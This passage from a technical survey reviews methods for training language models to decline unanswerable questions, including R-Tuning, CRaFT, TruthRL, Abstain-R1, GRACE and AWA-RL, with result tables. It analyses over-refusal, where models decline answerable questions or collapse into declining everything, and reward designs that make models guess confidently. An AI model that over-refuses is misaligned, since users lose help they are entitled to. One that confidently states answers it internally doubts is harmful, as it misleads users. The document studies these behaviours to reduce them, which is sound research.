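Refusal accuracy remained low even after DPO, ranging from 5.1% for the smallest OLMo model to 19.3% for the largest, compared with 73.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A refusal counts as accurate only if the model names the correct reason for declining, so this measure understates how often the models declined when they should. The DPO versions were made by further training the SFT versions, so the extra data could explain part of the improvement. The results support Muhamed and colleagues' conclusion that selective refusal is trainable,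 but they don't show that DPO is better than an equal amount of additional SFT.

### R-Tuning

Trust-Align labels a question by what its documents contain, while *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) labels it by whether the model can already answer it correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it trains the model to produce the reference answer whether or not the model has learned the fact.

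The method first runs the model once on each training question and compares its answer with the reference. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, all training examples keep their reference answers, and each answer is followed by a question asking whether the model is sure. The target response is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. The trained model can then answer a question and report its confidence, and an operator can set a threshold on that confidence.

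A variant replaces the reference answers in the uncertain set with an expression of uncertainty. Later studies often use it with "I don't know" as the target. This variant is simpler, but it fixes the balance between answering and declining during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the main version of R-Tuning on three early open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on single datasets. The 13-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, from 51.9 to 68.9, on exam subjects like those it had trained on.

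They also report higher accuracy on the questions the model answers. This figure doesn't measure over-refusal, because a model that answered only its ten easiest questions could score 100%.

### Why relabeling can cause over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024; a different Zhu from the SABER study) examined the version that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They report that it cut accuracy over all questions by more than a third, from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. They trace the resulting over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

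The first, which they call static conflict, arises when similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model is asked when two minor treaties were signed and gets one year right and the other wrong. The two questions may have almost the same internal representation in the model, but training rewards answering one and refusing the other. The model cannot easily learn the difference, so it also refuses questions it could have answered. Labels based on a single attempt make this worse, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

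To measure the conflict, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the questions:

conflict rate = (refusal examples that closely resemble an answer example) / (all refusal examples)

Two examples counted as closely similar if their cosine similarity was above a set cut-off, such as 0.97. Many refusal examples met this standard across several models and datasets.

The second conflict, called dynamic conflict, arises because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, a step they call rehearsal training. They then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had originally been below 50%. A label of "I don't know" based on the original model may therefore be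 outdated before training ends. The 69% figure overstates the problem somewhat, since it counts even a rise from 10% to 15%, after which the model still doesn't know the answer.

Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the examples before training:

1. It measures how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled answers.
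2. It runs rehearsal training and measures correctness again.
3. For the answer examples, it keeps the questions that the model usually gets right and is most certain about.
4. For the refusal examples, it keeps the questions that the model usually gets wrong and is least certain about, after discarding those that improved in rehearsal.
5. It fine-tunes the original model on the examples that remain.

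Using certainty greatly reduced the number of similar questions with opposite labels, and Zhu and colleagues report that CRaFT reduces over-refusal and improves overall performance. However, the filter favors uncertain errors as refusal examples, so it is most likely to leave out questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, where a refusal would help users most.

These conflicts should matter less under a documents-only rule. A label that depends on the documents does not become outdated when the model learns a new fact. Similar inputs with opposite labels can even be useful if the text shows why the labels differ, for example when one passage gives a treaty's date and a nearly identical passage omits it. Trust-Align's unanswerable pairs rely on this contrast.

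### Training with documents in view

R-Tuning's examples contain no documents, so a model trained on them may behave differently when a search step supplies some. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compared the "I don't know" form of R-Tuning with four kinds of in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training examples. All versions started from Qwen2.5-7B and used the same training questions.

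The table shows results from tests with ten irrelevant passages, except for the last overall accuracy column, which is for tests with one relevant passage and nine irrelevant ones. Known questions are those the original model could reliably answer without documents. The share of unknown questions declined is calculated from the published rates. Overall accuracy counts both right answers and proper refusals.

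| Training | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy, one relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 76% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Irrelevant passages, with refusals | 27.0% | 58% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Relevant passages, always answering | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 82.7% |
| Relevant and irrelevant passages, always answering | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 82.0% |
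| Mixture: irrelevant passages with refusals, plus relevant and irrelevant passages with answers | 2.0% | 10% | 46.0% | 82.7% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. It raised refusals of known and unknown questions by similar amounts, so it mostly made the model more cautious. Only training on irrelevant passages clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. In those examples, the target was the reference answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise.

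The two methods that always trained the model to answer eliminated over-refusal only because the models stopped declining altogether. The model trained on the mixture declined only a tenth of the unknown questions, perhaps because too few of its training examples contained refusals. In theory, the mixture was the best design, since it included relevant passages, irrelevant passages and refusals.

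All the trained models had lower overall accuracy than the original model when one passage contained the answer. The model trained on irrelevant passages did worst, declining 23.0% of these questions. None of its training examples had a passage that supplied a fact the model lacked, so its training didn't teach it that a good passage can make it possible to answer a question it couldn't answer alone.

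Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context fine-tuning mitigates over-refusal and R-Tuning makes it worse. That conclusion depends on a rule that allows answers from parametric knowledge. Under a documents-only rule, R-Tuning would do better than training on irrelevant passages on both measures. Its over-responsiveness rate with ten irrelevant passages would be 28.3%, compared with 57.7%, and its over-refusal rate with one relevant passage would be 7.0%, compared with 23.0%. An operator who used the study's preferred method for a documents-only assistant could easily end up with the worse model.

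### Mixed results with Mistral

Joren and colleagues tried a simpler approach, fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from either MuSiQue or HotpotQA, each with its retrieved context. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one version of the training data, they kept all the reference answers. In two others, they changed 20% of the answers to "I don't know", choosing them at random in one and only from examples whose context Gemini had labeled insufficient in the other.

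| Training | MuSiQue: right | MuSiQue: declined | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: declined | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

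The refusal examples made the model decline slightly more often than training on answers alone did, but much less often than it had before fine-tuning. They also reduced the number of right answers. Both versions trained to say "I don't know" gave more wrong answers than the original model, though the researchers had hoped for fewer.

The labels may explain much of this. When the examples relabeled "I don't know" are chosen at random, nothing in the input indicates when to decline. Choosing them from examples with insufficient contexts should help, but about 56% of the HotpotQA contexts were insufficient, or roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 examples, and only 400 of those were relabeled. The other 720 or so still trained the model to answer when the context was insufficient.

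The way Joren and colleagues chose the final model may also have discouraged refusals. Results varied widely during training, and they kept the version with the most right answers. Like the right-or-wrong grading in most benchmarks, that criterion gives no credit for a correct refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out teaching a model to decline through supervised fine-tuning, especially since supervised fine-tuning on the Trust-Align data produced models that declined many unanswerable questions.

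### Choosing the training examples

Raising the share of unanswerable examples probably works like raising the threshold for answering, because a model that sees many refusals in training will need stronger evidence before it answers. No single share is right for every system. About a third worked reasonably well in Trust-Align, while a fifth had little effect in the Mistral experiment, where the labels conflicted. Developers can reasonably start by matching the mix of questions that users ask, then train two or three versions with different shares and compare their split answer rates on held-out questions. Each change to the share requires another round of training, so it is usually easier to use fine-tuning to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and a separate gate to adjust how often it declines.

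The difficulty of training examples can matter more than their number. For Llama 3 8B, Song and colleagues got their best trust scores on QAMPARI and ELI5 by keeping only the worst quarter of the faulty responses instead of the worst half. They suggest that milder errors add little new information and may cause overfitting. The smaller set also helped Llama 3.2 1B on ASQA, widening the gap between *a* and *b* from 24 to 30 points, but it narrowed the gap for Qwen2.5 3B from 32 to 28. Answerable examples should be difficult too. If every answerable question has an obvious answer in its sources, and every unanswerable question has sources that almost answer it, the model may learn to decline whenever the evidence takes some effort to find.

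A fixed refusal sentence, like the apology that Song and colleagues used, is easy for a model to learn but doesn't tell the user what is missing. To get refusals such as "The files give the 2024 price but not the current one," a trainer needs targets that describe the gap in each example and must check that the descriptions are accurate. R-Tuning's original form, in which the model answers and then states whether it is sure, may suit an operator who wants to adjust the threshold for declining later.

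The labeling method has to match the operator's rule for which questions are answerable. For a documents-only assistant, an entailment model or a sufficiency rater can judge whether the documents are enough to answer each question, and the same labels work for any model. If parametric knowledge is allowed, the labels must come from testing the particular model, ideally with several attempts per question. Zhang and colleagues also tried labeling without reference answers, by asking the model each question ten times and marking the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as uncertain. This generally worked better than their main method, but always marking half as uncertain will mislabel many questions if the model knows far more or far less than 50% of them.

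Errors in the reference claims can also cause labeling errors. Song and colleagues took three claims from each ELI5 answer, and these sometimes left out important information. For a question about why burns blister, the claims omitted that blisters protect the skin underneath. A passage that explained only this protective role would support none of the claims, so training could teach the model to decline a question that the passage partly answers. The same entailment model also labeled the test questions, so a trained model can score well by learning the labeler's mistakes. To detect this, people should label at least part of the final test set.

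## Reinforcement learning and the reward for declining

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train a model on responses prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses during training, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often use RL to improve reasoning in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The reward for declining a question during this training strongly affects whether the model keeps declining.

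### What declining earns

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it favors guessing, just as right-or-wrong grading does. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while declining earns 0. If wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so declining is better. This is the cost rule with *c* = 1, under which a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

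Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one question, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight responses has one right answer, four wrong answers and three refusals.

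| Response | Two-level reward | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 2.65 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Declined | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |

The two-level reward discourages refusals and wrong answers equally. The three-level reward encourages refusals in this group because wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with five right answers and three refusals, it would discourage refusals, giving each an advantage of −1.29.

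If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Under the two-level reward, this happens whenever no response is right, so the model never learns that declining is better than inventing an answer.

### How ordinary rewards erode declining

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters declined problems with no solution, before and after reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They call the drop in declining the "hallucination tax". Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

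To teach models to decline questions they cannot settle, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the question gives the average of the rest but not where the list starts. After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. When its training included unanswerable problems, the model worked out that many lists fit and replied that it didn't know.

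Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones was enough for three of the four models.

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems, ordinary RL | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | Grade-school math accuracy, ordinary RL | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
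| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The 1.5B model needed a share of 30%, and at that share it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions on average. At a share of 50%, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The reward helps explain why the share of unanswerable problems matters. The model earns 1 for solving an answerable problem, 1 for declining an unanswerable one and 0 otherwise. If a problem has probability *u* of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it with probability *p* if it were answerable, declining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, a model that cannot tell the two kinds apart earns more by declining only when *p* is below about 11%. If 50% are unanswerable, declining always earns such a model at least as much as answering.

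Shi and colleagues also report that the training transfers to factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B declined 94% of unanswerable ones, up from 1% before training. That test included no answerable questions, so the model might decline many of those too. About 13% of the rewritten problems they checked by hand were faulty. Some of these were still solvable, so part of the training rewarded over-refusal.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, with 20 datasets covering false premises, missing context and unknown answers. Two models fine-tuned to reason declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. This figure is weak evidence about RL, because both models learned to reason mainly by imitating other models' worked solutions.

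Their better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Correct refusals generally increased through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell after RL with checkable answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to decline. Switching thinking on or off in one model is a separate comparison, and it had mixed effects in the *Minecraft* study.

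Reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions when they work from retrieved documents. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 4B with a version trained using ARENA, an RL method whose reward does not account for missing evidence. The original model declined 42.2% of unanswerable questions about research papers, and the ARENA-trained version declined 20.7%. On HotpotQA, the shares were 60.8% and 38.7%. The two versions used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

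### TruthRL's three-level reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B when given retrieved documents and tested on CRAG, a set of factual questions for testing retrieval systems. The share declined is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
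|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, reference answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RL, two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| RL, three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-level version used rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but GRPO computes the same advantages either way. The three-level reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the two-level version. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

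The study doesn't report separate answer rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly, so its over-responsiveness there was low. Its over-refusal rate is harder to judge, but the small loss of right answers suggests it was modest, at least measured against the questions the two-level version could answer.

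Wei and colleagues also varied *d*, the reward for declining. With *c* = 1, the threshold under the cost rule is (1 + *d*)/2.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −50 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −21 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | −13 |

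They conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining, but that conclusion follows from their score, which sets *c* at 1. At *c* = 4, the model rewarded for declining does better, though all three models do worse than a program that declines every question.

Learning from the model's current responses seems to help. On the same questions, one round of DPO scored 6.8 at *c* = 1, compared with 37.2 for TruthRL. Repeating DPO on fresh responses raised the score to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth.

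### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A model can earn TruthRL's reward for declining with a bare "I don't know". Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, wanted the model to identify what is missing when it declines. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on the problems that Shi and colleagues had built, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was as follows.

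| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not applicable |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| Declines without naming the gap | −1 | 0.3 |
| Declines and names the gap | −1 | 1 |

A small language model decides whether the stated gap matches a reference explanation.

Wrong answers to answerable questions carry no penalty here, so the model has no reason to decline a question just because it is hard. It should decline only if it is fairly sure that the question is unanswerable. Suppose the model would solve a problem half the time if the problem were answerable. Declining then earns a higher expected reward than answering when *u*, the probability that the problem is unanswerable, is above 60% if the model can identify what is missing, and above 83% if it cannot.

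The tests used about 2,900 questions. The last column counts refusals that also named the gap correctly.

| Version | Right, answerable | Over-refusal | Declined, unanswerable | Declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| RL only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
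| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for over-refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Liang and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10.3 points higher on answerable ones and almost never over-refused, so learning to decline made the model worse at answering them than it would otherwise have been.

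The version trained with RL alone declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but correctly named the gap in only 8.5%, even though doing so earned 0.7 more reward. A small model rarely names the right gap by chance, so RL has few successes to reinforce. Most of the ability to name the gap came from the worked examples, and removing the extra reward lowered the final result by only 4.9 points.

### Rewards for models that use documents

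Zhao and colleagues designed GRACE's reward for a rule that the model must answer only from the documents. They built training cases by adding or removing the passages that support the answer, while keeping other search results that looked relevant. A correctly formatted response earns 0.5, and correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient adds 1. When the evidence is sufficient, the model earns more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer.

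| Model and questions | Right, answerable: before | Right, answerable: after | Declined, unanswerable: before | Declined, unanswerable: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, research papers | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, research papers | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

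On the research papers, both models became much better at detecting missing evidence and lost few correct answers. On HotpotQA, Llama went from declining too often to answering more than half of the questions it should have declined.

The "declined" columns include some hedges, in which GRACE marks the evidence as insufficient but still adds an answer from memory. The reward does not check that answer. An operator who wants refusals with no answer attached should change the reward function so that hedges receive no reward.

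Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, worked with a search agent based on Qwen2.5 7B, which can search Wikipedia several times before it responds. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a varying reward for declining. It first measures the share *p* of attempts at each training question that the model gets right, then sets

base reward for declining = 1 − *p*^γ

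where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, declining earns about 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. The method lowers the reward when the model declines more often than expected and raises it when the model declines less often. Without that adjustment, declining pays below a 50% chance of success when γ is 1, and below roughly 25% when it is 0.2.

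These figures are averages over three sets of questions that require combining facts, and the models were first fine-tuned on worked searches. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

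With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL produced about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward, but its share of right answers was 4.1 points higher, so it did more than shift the threshold for declining. The study also tried the simpler remedy of adding unanswerable questions to the training data. When these made up 30% of the data, a model trained with RL from scratch had a refusal rate of 52.2%, compared with only 1.8% for a model fine-tuned first. The 10% share that worked for mathematics is therefore a poor guide for a search agent.

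Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, instead estimate reliability from the group itself. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* is the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of its tokens, an answer earns

2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*k* − *y*)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore receives a reward of −1.41, compared with −1.05 at 30% confidence. The reward for declining is 0.5(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the estimated probability that the model answers the question correctly less than half the time. In the earlier group, with one right answer and four wrong ones, *q* is 0.89 and each refusal receives 0.39. If four had been right and one wrong, each refusal would receive −0.39. Across two models and three question sets, CalibraRL improved the accuracy of the answers given and reduced average calibration error by 30.8%.

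### Collapse into always declining

A small reward for declining can teach a model to decline almost every question. When Fengji Zhang and colleagues trained the search agent from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of the questions and got none right. In theory, that reward favors declining only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%.

GRPO's normalization is a likely explanation. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal worth 0.05, the refusal's advantage is 2.65, exactly what a right answer would get in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. An untrained search agent often gets every attempt at a hard question wrong, so such groups are common. Once the agent refuses every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and it gets no signal to start answering again. Fine-tuning on successful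 searches first makes right answers more common, and afterward even a fixed refusal reward of 0.2 produced only 23.9% refusals.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why the KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a model close to its original behavior, can fail as a safeguard. If *P* is the probability of answering, the pull from the reward and the penalty's pull back toward the original model are both multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.01 when *P* is 1%. The safeguard therefore weakens as the model approaches total refusal.

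A collapse into declining every question can be mistaken for progress because it can raise the average reward. If a model gets 30% of the questions right under the three-level reward, answering everything earns an average of −0.4 per question, while declining everything earns 0. A developer should therefore track the answer rate on answerable questions throughout training, as well as the reward.

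In the analysis, collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average and questions share a limited internal signal. Because of this shared signal, learning to decline hard questions also suppresses answers to easy ones. The proofs cover simplified models and do not fully extend to ordinary language models. But in an experiment with a 1.5B model, the penalty took only ten training steps or fewer to suppress answers to questions the model could still solve. A single run with a 7B model eventually recovered.

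Normalization can also override the penalty a developer chooses. If a group contains seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues calculate that in such a group, a penalty of 4.5, which should produce a threshold of 82%, has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which produces a threshold of 50%.

A faulty answer checker can also cause collapse. In one TruthRL experiment, Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to judge answers. Their published scores imply that the trained model declined 96.4% of the questions and got none right. The rule probably marked many correct but differently worded answers as wrong, so answering rarely earned a reward.

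### One threshold for every use

A fixed reward trains a model to accept the same risk of error in every application. TruthRL's reward, for example, favors answering over declining whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Changing the reward, or AWA-RL's courage factor, requires another round of training.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the target in the prompt would avoid this if models followed the target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to do so, in which each question came with a randomly chosen confidence target and a matching penalty for wrong answers. The trained model's refusal rate barely responded to the target, and it declined too often even at a target of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence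 Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, a method meant to let one model adapt to whatever target the prompt gives.

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to decline. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *k*, and the reward for the report is 1 − (*y* − *k*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when the reported confidence matches the chance of being right. If an answer is 30% likely to be right, reporting 30% yields an average reward of 0.79, while reporting 90% yields 0.43. A separate reward for right answers gives the model an incentive to solve the question. After training, the operator picks a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it.

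In their experiments, this increased the share of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration. It is probably the better design for a developer whose model will serve many operators, since each can set a threshold without retraining. But the model always produces an answer, so every deployment needs a gate to withhold guesses, and an agent that bypasses it will receive them.

### Model sizes and released products

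Most of these results come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the gains may be smaller in larger ones. TruthRL offers the best evidence on scale. With retrieved documents, it cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers on CRAG from 26.4% to 17.3%, while right answers fell only from 58.5% to 57.9%. That 9.1-point drop in wrong answers compares with 24.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

It is unclear whether any developer uses such rewards in a commercial model. Researchers at Meta helped develop TruthRL, and researchers at Alibaba helped develop AWA-RL, whose weights are public, but this does not establish how either company trains its main products.

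## Telling a better model from one that only declines more

A model that declines every question will correctly decline all the unanswerable ones. So when a new prompt or a round of training produces more correct refusals, an operator has to find out whether the model now judges its sources better or is only more reluctant to answer. The best way to start is to plot the model's answer rate on answerable questions against its answer rate on unanswerable ones.

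### Reading the plot

Models can be plotted on a graph with the share of answerable questions they attempt (*a*) on the horizontal axis and the share of unanswerable questions they decline (1 − *b*) on the vertical axis. A perfect model is in the top right corner, a program that answers everything is at the bottom right, and one that declines everything is at the top left. A program that decides at random whether to answer falls on the straight line between the bottom right and top left corners. Raising a real model's threshold for answering moves it up and to the left along a curve. The better the model tells answerable questions from unanswerable ones, the closer that curve comes to the top right corner.

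Thakur and colleagues draw a frontier through their *Minecraft* results. For each minimum attempt rate, it shows the highest share of unanswerable questions that any tested system declined while meeting that minimum. A change moves a model beyond the frontier if the model then reaches a combination of the two rates that no tested system had matched. With one search, ten of the 40 configurations lie on the frontier, including these six.

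| Configuration | Answerable attempted | Unanswerable declined | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 99.9% | 15.6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.6% | 33.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 99.0% | 58.0% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% | 71.3% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% | 83.3% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 87.7% | 2.0 |

The drop in attempt rate that accompanies a given rise in correct refusals is much larger at one end of the frontier than at the other. From Qwen3.5 27B to Gemma 3 27B, the attempt rate falls by 1.5 points and correct refusals rise by almost 56. From Gemma 4 31B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attempt rate falls by 17 points and correct refusals rise by only 4.4. If 90% of users' questions were answerable, choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash over Gemma 4 31B would give up about 15 attempted answers per hundred questions to prevent 0.4 unsupported ones.

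The frontier connects results from different models, so it doesn't show how any one model would respond to a new threshold. Being on it also doesn't prove that a model has good judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash is on the frontier because no other configuration declined as many unanswerable questions.

The last column of the table estimates each model's discrimination from its two rates. In the earlier example with two bell curves, *a* equals Φ((μ_A − *t*)/σ) and *b* equals Φ((μ_U − *t*)/σ). Applying the inverse of Φ to each and subtracting removes the threshold *t*:

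separation = Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*) = (μ_A − μ_U)/σ

Psychologists call this quantity d′ ("d-prime"). It is 0 for random answering and 2 for the invented model in that example. If a change leaves d′ the same, moving the threshold could have produced the same result.

Small differences in this column mean little, because the estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not, and it is unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, the 95% interval for Qwen3.5 27B's attempt rate starts at 99.2%, and using that rate would lower the model's separation from 2.1 to 1.4.

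### Comparing two models at equal coverage

The plot doesn't show whether the answers are right. A coverage-accuracy curve does, for any system that gives a score with each answer. As the system releases its answers one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, the curve plots the share of released answers that are right (accuracy) against the share of questions answered (coverage). The curve usually starts high on the left, where the system has released only its highest-scoring answers, and falls toward the right. If one system's curve is above another's at every coverage, that system is better for any operator. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much coverage the operator needs.

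Comparing two systems at their default settings can make the worse one look better. Suppose the old system is the invented gate from the discussion of cut-offs, which released 307 of 500 answers at a cut-off of 0.80, with 91.2% right. A new model answers 247 of the same questions and gets 229 right, or 92.7%. But at a cut-off of 0.90 the old system also releases 247 answers, and 235 of them, or 95.1%, are right, so the new model is less accurate at equal coverage.

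Many models give no usable confidence score, so each provides only one point instead of a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. We can still compare them roughly, because withholding answers at random leaves the expected accuracy of the remaining answers unchanged. If a new model answers far fewer questions than the old one and its answers are no more accurate, its extra refusals improved accuracy no more than random refusals would have.

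### Evidence for a hard tradeoff

Muhamed and colleagues describe a fundamental tradeoff between false refusals and missed refusals. On their single-passage questions, the rates of the two errors had a correlation of −0.78 across models.

| Model | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 1.4 |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% | 1.4–1.7 |
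| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 1.7 |

GPT-4o may have done worse than the table suggests, because the same paper also gives its refusal rate on unanswerable questions as 88.4%. At that rate, it would have answered up to 11.6% of them, and its separation would be about 0.9.

The rates for answerable questions overstate how often these models decline ordinary requests, because every "answerable" question in this comparison contains a low-intensity defect.

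We would expect a strong negative correlation if developers had set different thresholds on models that were similarly good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the figures above fit that explanation. By the separation formula, if o4-mini had a threshold strict enough to decline 62.8% of the answerable questions, it would answer about 2% of the unanswerable ones, close to GPT-4o's 4.3%. But this doesn't mean that any one model must get worse at one task to improve at the other.

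*Minecraft* questions test this more directly, because Thakur and colleagues compared three models trained to decline with the original models. Two are Qwen2.5 models trained with Trust-Align, the preference method that relies only on documents. The third is Abstain-R1, the 3B model that learned through reinforcement learning to name what is missing. The original models' attempt rates below are calculated from their accuracy scores.

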